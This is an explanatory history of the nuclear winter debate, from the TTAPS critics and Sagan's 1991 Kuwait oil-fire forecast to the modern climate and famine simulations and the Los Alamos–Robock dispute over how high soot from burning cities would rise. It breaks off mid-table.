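S. Fred Singer, a physicist who later became a prominent sceptic of global warming, wrote for the Independent Institute that the hypothesis was "politics disguised as science". He thought the group had contrived it to produce the result they wanted. Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know what a war would do, but he did not directly dispute that smoke could cool the climate.

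Sagan drew policy conclusions from the science. Within weeks of the Science paper, he published his case for cutting the arsenals by more than 90%, and in 1990 he and Turco were about to publish a book that called for reducing each side to a few hundred warheads. Some people who shared his concern about nuclear weapons thought his proposals went beyond what the evidence supported. Seitz quotes Al Gore as telling a symposium that the hypothesis was "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine".

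But advocating a policy does not show that someone rigged a calculation to support it. The Defense Department's partial agreement is good evidence against Singer's version. Weinberger and Wagner opposed the cuts Sagan wanted and so had an interest in rejecting the physics, yet both accepted that a nuclear winter was possible. The physics did not lead to only one policy either, since Maccabee used the same possibility to argue for civil defence, missile defence and more accurate weapons.

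Teller had interests of his own, since he worked at Lawrence Livermore and supported the Strategic Defense Initiative. Ross points out that the weapons laboratories benefited from the military build-up that Sagan's argument threatened. Smithsonian magazine likens Teller's tactics to Sagan's, saying that Teller selected data that exaggerated the Soviet threat and Sagan emphasised the most extreme forecasts. Ross, writing for the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, concludes that neither side was politically neutral.

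Those interests help explain why some scientists spoke out, but they do not predict very well who criticised TTAPS. George Rathjens of MIT, who chaired the arms control group Council for a Livable World, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". An internal 1983 study at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had supported the possibility of severe cooling.

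Critics also said the politics made it risky to disagree. According to Seitz, the physicist Freeman Dyson said privately in early 1984 that TTAPS was "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", but despaired of correcting the public record. "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" he asked. Seitz collected similar remarks from other eminent physicists. These remarks show that distinguished people had a low opinion of the work, but most do not identify an error that anyone could check.

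Rathjens did offer a result that could be checked. In January 1990, in a New York Times article that Seitz also reprints, he reported that he had put lower smoke estimates by R. D. Small into a standard model and found a midsummer cooling of about 9 °C, just below the new TTAPS range of 10 to 20 °C. Small thought that at most 1,475 Tg of material would burn in the United States, and proportionately less in Europe and the Soviet Union, while Turco and his colleagues assumed 5,075 Tg in all. Turco responded by calling Rathjens and Seitz "nonspecialists with political axes to grind". Here the complaint about how dissent was treated was justified, because the disagreement was over the amount of fuel and Turco's remark did not address it.

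By then Stephen Schneider, who had done as much as anyone to lower the estimates, said he no longer had a major problem with the TTAPS figures. Another researcher told the newspaper, "It's nice to see these guys acting like scientists again."

### Where historians disagree

Lawrence Badash, who wrote a book on the history of the controversy, argued that Sagan went to the public partly because the Reagan administration was hostile to the policy that nuclear winter seemed to require. If Sagan expected officials to ignore him, he had a reason to address voters. Badash also thought that Sagan's celebrity made him easy to attack. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that people faulted Sagan for strutting on television, in a way that most scientists found hard to identify with.

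Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway put more of the blame on Sagan's opponents. In *Merchants of Doubt* they write that supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative "decided to attack the messenger", first Sagan and then science in general. Hawkish physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to support missile defence. It pressed news organisations to balance critical coverage with favourable views, and later used the same tactics against climate science. This account fits the institute and probably Teller, but it does not explain Rathjens, or Katz, who had helped write the academy's report.

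Matthias Dörries, another historian, found surprising similarities between people on opposite sides and differences within the TTAPS group. In 1990, for example, Turco told The New York Times that he had never expected the cold and darkness would be enough to end the human race, and he attributed that idea to Sagan and others. Sagan's public statements therefore did not represent the views of all five authors.

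Paul Rubinson has challenged historians who dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement. He argues that the idea influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons even though scientists disputed it, and that it resonated in the Soviet Union too. His view is compatible with the charge of overclaiming, because a claim can influence people whether or not the evidence supports it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory lists the "problematic mixture of science and politics" among the reasons that interest in nuclear winter faded after the end of the Cold War.

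### Five claims put to Congress

A more specific test of the charge is whether the TTAPS paper, the biologists' companion paper or the academy panel supported each claim at the time Sagan and his colleagues brought it to Congress, regardless of what later models found.

The Christian Science Monitor reported that witnesses in July 1984 spoke of temperatures falling to −15 °C or lower. That was roughly right for the middle of a continent. The TTAPS abstract gave a range of −15 to −25 °C, and the baseline low, which Maccabee gives as −23 °C, rises to about −12 °C inland with the paper's own allowance for ocean heat. The figure was wrong for land in general, because the paper's allowance for coasts puts temperatures there at about 2 °C. Five months later, the academy panel's report, the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), gave a probable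 summer cooling of 10 to 25 °C. If land is normally at 25 °C in summer, that would leave it between 0 and 15 °C, well above the witnesses' figure.

Sagan was wrong to call the calculations "conservative." Some of the largest errors he had described in *Foreign Affairs* exaggerated the cold, and the academy panel considered a baseline with the same optical depth as those calculations to be a middle estimate.

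Sagan told the committee that a few hundred to a few thousand weapons could cause a nuclear winter and that nobody knew the precise number. The evidence supported this claim. TTAPS had calculated severe effects from 1,000 warheads on city centres, and Sagan's range was wide enough to allow for a large error in the smoke estimate. Ehrlich was less cautious at the Senate forum, and his statement that 5,000 weapons would be "far above threshold" went beyond the evidence. TTAPS used two smoke figures for city centres, and 5,000 weapons at the lower figure would make about as much smoke as 1,700 at the higher one. Sagan's published range for the threshold was 500 to 2,000 weapons, so 5,000 might not be far above it.

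**Spread to the Southern Hemisphere.** The scientists also warned that smoke might cross the equator. They had grounds to call this possible but not to predict it, because the TTAPS model had no winds and so could not calculate the crossing. The TTAPS paper said only that the heating of the smoke might speed its movement south. *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983) similarly qualified its description of effects on the Southern Hemisphere with the phrase "as now seems possible".

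The evidence supported the biologists' statement that human extinction "cannot be excluded", but only because the statement was so weak. Sagan's phrase "real danger" was unsupported if he meant that anyone had shown extinction to be at all likely.

Seitz found an example of how such claims grew. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan quoted the biologists' forthcoming paper as saying that a war between the superpowers was likely to change the environment enough to cause an extinction as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. According to Seitz, that passage is not in the published paper. Its abstract says that the extinction of a large fraction of the Earth's species "seems possible". Sagan's article therefore attributed to the biologists a stronger claim than the one that passed peer review.

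### The forecasts of January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to the country's oil wells if a coalition led by the United States attacked. On 22 January 1991, after the war had begun, satellites detected smoke from several wells and refineries. That night Sagan appeared on the ABC programme Nightline. According to Discover (1992), he said the effects would be very similar to those of Tambora, the eruption that Maccabee had used against him. Harvests failed in North America and western Europe the year after Tambora erupted, which became known as the year without a summer. Sagan said such failures seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere too.

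Eight days later he published the argument in the Los Angeles Times as *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). Self-lofting would carry the soot upwards, and westerly winds would take it over Iran, India and southern China. The burning wells would replace the soot that rain removed. The smoke might cover 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. Even if it covered only South Asia, it could cause droughts and frosts, and one freezing night is enough to destroy a rice crop.

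Sagan acknowledged that he could not be certain, but he thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was "likely enough that it should affect the war plans of the nations involved". He urged Iraq not to burn the wells and the coalition not to bomb large numbers of oil facilities. As in 1983, he was asking governments to act on a severe risk before anyone could confirm it.

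*Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991) reported that John Birks, who with Crutzen had first raised the issue of smoke, thought the climate would suffer significantly only if Iraq ignited 300 to 500 pressurised wells. These would burn two million barrels a day and put a million tonnes of soot into the air in a month. Birks expected temperatures below freezing where thick patches of smoke lingered for several days.

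Turco's calculations suggested a milder outcome than the one Sagan described on television. He found that the Middle East might cool by up to 5 degrees on average and that a layer of smoke too thin to notice would spread over the hemisphere. Turco later blamed television for the difference, telling Discover that the conditions drop out in a short interview and "you get saddled with one prediction". But Sagan had more room in the newspaper, and there he still described a disaster in South Asia as likely enough to change a war plan.

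Other scientists had already forecast much smaller effects. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news report in Science that January, said that Livermore and the British Meteorological Office expected little change in global temperatures, though strong cooling was possible nearby. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible smoke cloud to a bad day at the Los Angeles airport. The Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops* reported that a consulting firm had told the Pentagon the smoke was unlikely to change the climate but would cause "massive and unprecedented pollution".

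Singer debated Sagan on Nightline. He expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and rain out within three to five days, according to *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018), an article in the conservative magazine American Thinker.

### What the aircraft found

Retreating Iraqi troops damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries in February 1991 and set 610 of them alight. The last fire burned until November. There were more fires than Birks had said would be needed for the predicted effects, so Sagan's defenders cannot say that his forecast failed because there were too few.

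Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. Hobbs and Radke reported the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, published in Science in 1992. The table compares these results and later weather reports with the January forecasts.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 1 million tonnes a month from 2 million barrels of oil a day (Birks) | about 100,000 tonnes a month from 4.6 million barrels a day |
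| Height of the smoke | about 0.9 km (Singer); mostly about 3 km (Small); upper troposphere (Turco) | generally well below 6 km, and never detected above it |
| Area affected | South Asia, and perhaps 20–40% of the Northern Hemisphere (Sagan) | mainly the Persian Gulf region |
| Asian monsoon | possible failure (Sagan and Turco); no effect (British and German teams) | no general failure |

Birks's figures imply that about 12% of the oil would turn into soot, since two million barrels a day is roughly 8 million tonnes a month. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes. The fires burned more than twice as much oil as Birks had assumed but produced about a tenth of the soot.

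The smoke had severe effects close to the fires. The thickest smoke let through only about 10% of the sunlight. Bahrain, some 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4 °C below normal. Hobbs and Radke agreed with Sagan that the effects in parts of the Gulf resembled a nuclear winter on a small scale.

The smoke stayed low partly because the fires were not intense enough to push it through the stable layers of air near the ground across the region. Sunlight heated the smoke strongly, at a rate of about 25 °C per day near noon, and aircraft crews saw some of it rise as a result, but not very high. The base of the stratosphere was about 13 kilometres up, more than twice as high as any smoke they found.

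The smoke was also paler than scientists had expected, so it absorbed less heat. Salty water came up the wells with the oil, and some fires gave off white plumes that were more than 80% salt and only about 4% soot. The combined smoke contained substantial amounts of both. Its particles took up water readily and helped clouds form, so rain probably removed them within days. The nuclear winter studies had assumed that fresh, oily soot would repel water. One Livermore scientist suspected that the smoke had increased rainfall in Asia, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992).

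Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. In the passage that American Thinker quotes, he recalled that it was pitch black at noon and 4 to 6 °C colder over the Gulf, but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes". This explanation is incomplete, because his 1991 article had not relied on smoke reaching the stratosphere. It had said that the smoke would stay too low to damage the ozone layer but could still ruin crops across Asia. His larger mistake, which he also admitted, was not sufficiently stressing the uncertainty of the calculations.

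### What the fires could test

The failed forecast is evidence about the forecasters' reliability. Turco had used scaled-down versions of his nuclear winter methods, and they predicted too much soot, too much lofting and too little rain. That matters in deciding how far to trust the same methods for nuclear winter itself, which nobody can observe.

The fires also directly tested one number in the nuclear winter calculations, the share of burning oil that becomes soot. In 1990 TTAPS had assumed 6%, which made oil the source of 36 of their 105 Tg of soot. Hobbs and Radke thought that oil fires in a nuclear war would resemble burning pools of oil more than burning wells. They measured two pool fires in Kuwait, which turned 1.6 and 2.8% of the oil into soot. At those rates, the oil in the TTAPS inventory would yield 10 to 17 Tg, reducing the total to between 79 and 86 Tg. Going by the July simulations,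 that would reduce a cooling of 20 °C by only about 2 °C, because most of the soot came from wood, plastics and asphalt.

Measurements of how much light the smoke absorbed were more favorable to the theory. The TTAPS paper had assumed that smoke from a burning city would scatter 60 to 65% of the light it blocked and absorb the rest. The combined Kuwait smoke scattered 50 to 60%, so even with all its salt it was slightly darker than the paper had assumed city smoke would be.

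Singer and Seitz cite the Kuwait fires as evidence against nuclear winter, but the fires were too small to test its central claim. If the soot stayed in the air for five days, only about 17,000 tonnes were aloft at any time. In the 1990 TTAPS estimate for a nuclear war, 84 million tonnes remained aloft after the early rain, about 5,000 times as much. A cloud as small as Kuwait's could not have cooled the hemisphere noticeably even if all of it had reached the stratosphere.

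The burning wells also could not show how high smoke from a burning city would rise. Kuwait's fires consumed roughly 630,000 tonnes of oil a day, but this was spread across hundreds of separate fires, each burning perhaps 1,000 tonnes a day. The fire at Hiroshima had about 454,000 tonnes of fuel within 12 square kilometres, and most of what burned did so within hours. Oil gives off two or three times as much heat per tonne as wood, but that is far too little to make up the difference between one well and one burning city.

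## Why severe estimates returned, 2007 to 2022

For about fifteen years after the Kuwait fires, climate modellers did almost no new work on nuclear winter. When they returned to it in 2007, they predicted cooling lasting a decade or more, while the studies of the 1980s had mostly covered weeks and months. They had a much better model of the atmosphere and the ocean, though no new measurements of burning cities. Several of them had taken part in the earlier debate. Brian Toon and Richard Turco were two of the five TTAPS authors, and Georgiy Stenchikov had worked with Vladimir Alexandrov on the Soviet calculations of 1983. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, who led the new climate simulations, had first modelled nuclear winter in 1984.

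### Taller models and longer runs

The climate models of the 1980s did not reach high enough or run long enough to follow smoke that rises as sunlight heats it. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) described these limits in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*. The model that Covey, Schneider and Thompson used in 1984 reached 20 kilometres up and ran for 20 days. The Los Alamos model reached 32 kilometres and ran for 40 days. TTAPS followed a single column of air for 300 days but kept the smoke within a fixed range of heights. Robock and his colleagues used ModelE, a NASA general circulation model that reaches 80 kilometres, and ran each simulation for ten years. Its ocean had 13 layers, with currents and sea ice that responded to the cold.

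In ModelE, self-lofting carries the soot into the upper stratosphere, far above the height that volcanic particles usually reach. The soot particles are so small that they sink very slowly. In a simulation that began with 150 Tg of smoke, 37% was still in the air after 4.6 years. Volcanic particles are larger and rise little, so only 37% of them remain after about a year.

Smoke that stays up this long dims several summers in a row. The ocean hardly cools in a few weeks of darkness, but it does over several years. After the sky clears, the ocean has to warm up again before the climate can recover. Together, these effects raised the estimated length of the cooling from months to years.

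The team had already tested ModelE on volcanic eruptions, and it correctly gave volcanic particles a lifetime of about twelve months. This is good evidence that the model moves particles through the stratosphere correctly, but it doesn't test self-lofting, because volcanic particles absorb too little light to lift themselves far.

### A hundred Hiroshima-size weapons

In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues estimated how much smoke a war would produce if two newer nuclear powers each exploded 50 weapons of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. They found no detailed survey of the burnable material in the big cities of developing countries, so they estimated it from population. Industrial countries had about 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in 1980. They multiplied this by the number of people living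 in the 13 square kilometres around each explosion, the area that burned at Hiroshima. They expected rain to remove a fifth of the soot, leaving about 1.6% of the fuel in the air as soot.

For 50 explosions over Indian cities, Toon and his colleagues estimated an average of 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or about 228 million tonnes over 650 square kilometres. The attack would produce 3.7 Tg of soot. The same attack on American cities would produce only 1.2 Tg, because they are less densely populated. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that fuel increases in proportion to population. The researchers thought that city dwellers in developing countries might have only about half as much fuel each as people in rich countries.

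Their analysis gave a range of 1 to 5 Tg for the whole war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues used 5 Tg, the top of that range, as their main case. They simulated releasing the soot over South Asia in mid-May and averaged three ten-year runs. Sunlight at the surface fell by as much as 15 watts per square metre worldwide, nearly four times the peak effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The globe cooled by 1.25 °C for several years and was still 0.5 °C colder than normal after ten. Rain and snowfall dropped by about 10%.

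A cooling of 1.25 °C is almost twice the warming of the previous century. In the simulation, most grain-growing regions of North America and Eurasia cooled by several degrees, which could ruin Canadian wheat, according to SCOPE's figures. The cooling lasted for a decade, compared with about a year after the Tambora eruption.

When the modellers released 1 Tg of smoke instead, temperature and rainfall changed by about a fifth as much after a year. The range of smoke that Toon and his colleagues had estimated therefore implied a global cooling of anywhere from about a quarter of a degree to more than a degree. Most public accounts used the higher figure. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) wrote at the start of *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, in Physics Today, that such a war "would pose a worldwide threat", a sentence that leaves out the milder end of their own range.

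Robock titled his 2011 commentary in Nature "Nuclear winter is a real and present danger", and the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink (2021) cites it. In his simulations, a war with 100 small weapons caused much less cooling than a nuclear winter, so the title applies only to a far larger war.

### What 50 and 150 Tg would do

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov simulated two cases of a war between the United States and Russia, one with 50 Tg of smoke and one with 150 Tg. In each simulation, the smoke entered the air over both countries during one week in May.

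In the simulation with 150 Tg of smoke, the surface lost up to 100 of the roughly 185 watts of sunlight per square metre it normally receives. The globe cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C colder than normal after ten. For comparison, it was about 5 °C colder at the depth of the last ice age. In summer, large areas of North America cooled by more than 20 °C and much of Eurasia by more than 30 °C. Global rain and snowfall fell by 45%, and the summer monsoons failed.

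The modellers also tracked the lowest temperature of each day at two places in important farming regions. It stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine. Afternoons could still be above freezing, but few crops would survive frost every night.

The 50 Tg case had about half the effect with a third of the smoke, because each extra teragram blocks less light than the one before. Robock and his colleagues judged that the cooling was not enough to call a nuclear "winter", though temperatures would still be as low as in the last ice age.

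The two cases describe very large wars. The team estimated that it would take every nuclear weapon in the world to produce about 150 Tg of smoke, and a third of them to produce 50 Tg. The National Academies later criticised studies that assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, and suggested that about half was more likely. If the amount of smoke is proportional to the number of weapons used, half the world's arsenal would produce about 75 Tg.

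### The old and new cooling compared

The table compares the 150 Tg case with the TTAPS baseline and with the central case of the July simulations that Turco and his colleagues reviewed in 1990. That central case fits the label "nuclear autumn". The optical depths include only absorption by the smoke.

| | TTAPS baseline, 1983 | Nuclear autumn, central case | Robock and colleagues, 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
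| Smoke | 225 Tg | about 36 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of mixed soot, smoke and dust |
| Optical depth over the Northern Hemisphere | about 1.4 | 1 | about 1.2 |
| Peak cooling of land | 38 °C on an all-land planet; about 27 °C inland after an allowance for the sea | 13 °C on average in the northern mid-latitudes; 30–35 °C or more on the coldest days inland | more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia |
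| Duration | months | weeks to months, with weaker cooling for perhaps a year or more | more than ten years |
| Food | harvests at risk for a year or so | harvests at risk for a year or so | harvests at risk for many years |

The optical depth of 1.2 follows from the team's assumption that each gram of its mixture absorbs the light falling on 2 square metres. So the new model did not start with a darker sky than the old ones. Going by the July simulations, an optical depth of 1.2 would cool northern mid-latitude land by about 14 °C on average. The 2007 figures are for the worst-hit regions, so they are not strictly comparable with that average, but peak cooling seems to have been somewhat stronger in the new model. The difference in how long the cooling lasted is much larger and clearer.

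Thompson and Schneider's phrase "nuclear autumn" influenced this debate for years. Robock and his colleagues complained that the word "autumn" had led some people in policy circles to believe that nuclear winter had been disproved, even though Thompson and Schneider had said that the effects would be large.

Robock's team also drew conclusions about policy, as Sagan had. It called on the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals immediately to the size of Britain's, France's and China's, which had 200 to 350 weapons each. It traced the end of the arms race to the public debate about the consequences of nuclear war, including nuclear winter, but acknowledged that it knew of no study of how much nuclear winter had mattered compared with other causes.

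### A second model

The team asked for tests with other climate models because its results might depend on ModelE, the one it had used. In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated the 150 Tg case in a second model. Live Science reported that the new study represented the Earth in finer detail. Each box in its grid covered about a quarter of the area of one in ModelE.

In the second model, 150 Tg of soot cooled the world's cropland by as much as 14.8 °C. The cooling peaked within two years and lasted more than ten. The peak is close to the 13 °C in the nuclear autumn studies, although those covered only northern land in July. Again, the biggest change is how long the cold lasts.

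The agreement between the two models makes it less likely that the decade of cold comes from a flaw in ModelE. The agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent study would provide, because some of the same people chose the same mass of smoke. The two cases are also less alike than their shared figure of 150 Tg suggests. If the soot in the later simulations absorbed light as strongly as the soot in the 2007 regional war study, it would absorb about three times as much light as the mixed smoke in ModelE.

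Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the 5 Tg case in another model in 2014. Models differ on how long the soot stays in the atmosphere. In ModelE it took six years to fall to 37% of its initial amount, and the National Academies found a range of roughly two to eight years across models. The same war could therefore give farmers two or three bad seasons or most of a decade of them.

### From cold to hunger

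In 2007 Robock's team inferred the danger to food from shorter growing seasons and less rain, without simulating crops. In 2022 several of the same scientists joined crop and fishery modellers to estimate how many people would go hungry. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

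| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
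| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The modellers simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat and applied the losses to all other crops. With 5 Tg of soot, the calories from the four crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. With 47 Tg they fell by up to half, and with 150 Tg by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell less because the sea cools less, but fish provide too few of people's calories to make up for the lost crops.

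The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. It also assumes that people eat half the grain that farmers now feed to animals, and the animals get the rest. Each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to stay active at a lower weight, and gives everyone else nothing. Sharing food this way keeps deaths as low as possible without trade. The population is that of 2010, or 6.7 billion in the countries covered.

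The end of trade matters most in the smallest war, the 5 Tg case, which would leave an estimated 255 million people without food. If trade had stopped in 2010 with no war or cooling, domestic harvests could have fed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food. The estimate for the war is lower because it assumes people also eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. With that grain, the world would have 13.5% more calories for people than in 2010, even after the cooling, and nobody would have to starve if countries shared food evenly. The estimate of 255 million therefore depends mainly on the assumption that trade stops.

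In the largest war, even equal sharing would not feed everyone. The calories available to people worldwide would fall by 77%, even if people ate half the grain now fed to animals. An equal share would be at most about 650 kilocalories a day, while a resting body needs about 1,145. Between these extremes, much depends on how people respond. The modellers found that even with 47 Tg there could be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, households wasted nothing and countries shared fairly.

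The modellers left out some measures that would save lives, such as hardier crops, greenhouses, farming in new places, and foods like seaweed and mushrooms that need little light. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination, which would cause more deaths. Nobody knows which set of omissions matters more. In the 5 Tg case, six other crop models gave a larger average loss than the one behind these estimates. Ross describes a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria that is now modelling food insecurity after a nuclear war as part of an international collaboration between crop modellers.

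News reports often shortened these results to two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and five billion from one between the United States and Russia. The modellers wrote that this many people "could die", which their calculations support. The calculated deaths reach two billion only with 250 or more warheads of 100 kilotons each, not with the hundred small weapons of the 2007 study.

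### Which claims of 1983 the new models support

The new models support the TTAPS group's basic claim that enough smoke could bring freezing summer temperatures to the middle of continents, but not Sagan's statement in Parade that all land except narrow strips of coast would fall to −25 °C. In ModelE, the most severe cooling was mostly in the northern continents, and 50 Tg of smoke did not produce a nuclear winter.

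The 1983 estimates of how long a nuclear winter would last turned out to be too short. Sagan had suspected that the worst effects might last more than a year, and in the new simulations they last several years. The biologists' warning about the Southern Hemisphere also looks more plausible than it did, because the soot in ModelE spreads around the globe and cools southern continents too.

The simulations give less support to Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The damage grows with the amount of soot, and there is no point at which a winter suddenly begins. Even 1 Tg has a small effect. This fits the view of scientists who told the General Accounting Office in 1986 that a fixed number of warheads made little sense. But Sagan was right that a few hundred warheads on cities could damage harvests worldwide, if they put as much soot into the stratosphere as the 2022 scenarios do. None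 of these studies tested his claim that dust from an attack on missile silos could cause an ice-age chill without any fires.

The simulations do not support Sagan's 1983 claim of a "real danger" of human extinction. Even in the 150 Tg case with no trade, there is enough food for about 1.4 billion people. The crop models do not include war damage or the collapse of governments, so they cannot rule out extinction either. By 2008, Toon, Robock and Turco were describing the original theory as a warning that most of humanity could starve. That is a smaller claim than Sagan's and is close to the 2022 estimates for the largest war.

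### Soot that starts out high

Every result in this section depends on soot starting high in the atmosphere or rising there soon after the simulation begins. The modellers chose an amount of smoke and placed it in the air, and none of the climate models simulated a burning city.

In the 2007 studies, the modellers placed the smoke in the upper troposphere, roughly 9 to 14 kilometres up. Toon and colleagues called this a conservative choice, the same word Sagan had used before the Joint Economic Committee. It is conservative compared with putting the smoke straight into the stratosphere, where intense forest fires have sometimes sent smoke. But they also wrote that smoke leaves a rising column at many different heights, and that much of it stays below the stratosphere even when the top of the column reaches that high. Putting all of it near the top of the troposphere makes the effects more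 severe than spreading it across those heights would.

Robock's team tested how much the starting height mattered by releasing the 5 Tg only one or two kilometres above the ground. In ModelE, rain removed about half of the soot within 15 days, but the other half still rose into the stratosphere, so a low release did not prevent a lasting effect. The team acknowledged that the model's grid boxes, each more than 400 kilometres wide, might be too coarse to show lofting properly, and that smoke from a real city might be paler than the soot in the model.

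Smoke from Kuwait's oil fires had stayed low even though the sun heated it strongly. Robock's team replied that the plumes were too small and mixed with clean air before they could rise far. Toon and his colleagues estimated that the fires at Hiroshima released heat about 7,000 times as fast as one burning oil well. Finer simulations by Stenchikov and others also showed small plumes spreading out and large ones rising. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the smoke from a city-sized fire as it rises.

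The amount of smoke in the large-war cases did not come from new research either. Robock and his colleagues chose 150 Tg partly because it was near the middle of the 20 to 290 Tg range that TTAPS gave in 1990, and they called the total amount of smoke the greatest uncertainty in their results. The 2022 estimate for the same amount of soot is based on 4,400 warheads hitting urban targets, eleven times as many as land in or near urban areas in the largest case the National Academies propose. In its 2025 report, the committee asked researchers to test a range of smoke heights, amounts and compositions instead of relying on simple assumptions about height.

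## The dispute over how much soot would rise, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to calculate how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, both of which climate modellers had assumed. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) took the familiar case of a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. They simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke, and concluded that significant global cooling was "highly unlikely".

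The Los Alamos team and Michael Mills and his colleagues broadly agree about how 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up would affect the climate, but they disagree about whether the fires would put it there. The Los Alamos team used the same climate model as Mills's group, which had found severe effects in 2014. When it simulated that much soot at that height, it got much the same cooling as earlier studies.

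### A fire in suburban Atlanta

Hess (2020), a retired meteorologist, compared the two groups in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. According to Hess, the team at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. It chose a suburb of Atlanta instead, because it had data on the buildings and vegetation there. The fuel averaged about 9 kilograms per square metre over an area 10 kilometres on each side. That is less than the average for American cities and far below the 40 or so usually needed for a firestorm.

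In other respects the team tried to simulate the worst case. It concentrated on fires without rubble, because rubble would have kept oxygen from the centre of the fire. It also assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot.

A hundred such fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg in the earlier studies. But most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. By one estimate from the published figures, only about 6% of the soot had reached the stratosphere after 40 minutes. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

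The words "highly unlikely" went beyond this evidence. A simulation showing that suburban fires in dry air would send little soot into the stratosphere could not establish how likely global cooling would be after attacks on the centres of Karachi and Delhi.

### The exchange of 2019

Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. They calculated that the 13 square kilometres around the explosion held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Even the 9 kilograms per square metre in the wider area was less than a tenth of what they had estimated for any of their 100 Indian and Pakistani targets. This was too little fuel to sustain a firestorm like Hiroshima's, which they regarded as the worst case. They also thought the wind was too strong and the air too dry, and pointed out that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although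 the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg had lasted for hours.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues at Los Alamos agreed that they had not produced a firestorm. They said the surface wind was only 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm limit of 3.6, and they answered the objection about fuel with two new simulations. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the fires produced about twice as much soot as before. With 720 kilograms, near the top of the range Toon's group had estimated for the leading targets in the two countries, they produced about six times as much.

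Roughly 72 times as much fuel therefore produced only six times as much soot. The share of the fuel that burned during the simulation must have fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier level. The team attributed this to intense fires using up oxygen faster than the surrounding air can replace it.

The team also defended the short simulation. Paper and other fine fuels burn within minutes and drive the strongest updraft. Their heat warms the air higher up, which makes it harder for later smoke to rise. Furniture and other thick materials can burn or smoulder for hours, but the team expected them to send less soot to great heights. This is central to the dispute because the severe estimates assume that all the fuel burns and that its smoke rises nearly to the stratosphere.

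The team thought a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because the buildings there are mostly concrete. Concrete does not burn, and the blast would turn much of it into rubble, hindering the fire. The argument is plausible, but the team's evidence for it came from Google Earth, which cannot show what is inside a building. Toon's group had not surveyed the buildings either. Hess suggested that researchers inspect buildings in person, including their cladding and insulation.

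By the end of the exchange, the Los Alamos team claimed less than it had in 2018. It wrote that researchers had to fill "critical gaps" before they could meaningfully assess the probability of a nuclear winter.

### The same war with two sets of numbers

The table applies the soot product to all 100 explosions to show where the two groups differ. Several entries are inferred from the published totals. For example, the fuel density of 240 kilograms is the average that yields 5 Tg with the other values that Toon's group used.

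| | Toon's group, as used by Mills | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1,300 km² | 10,000 km² |
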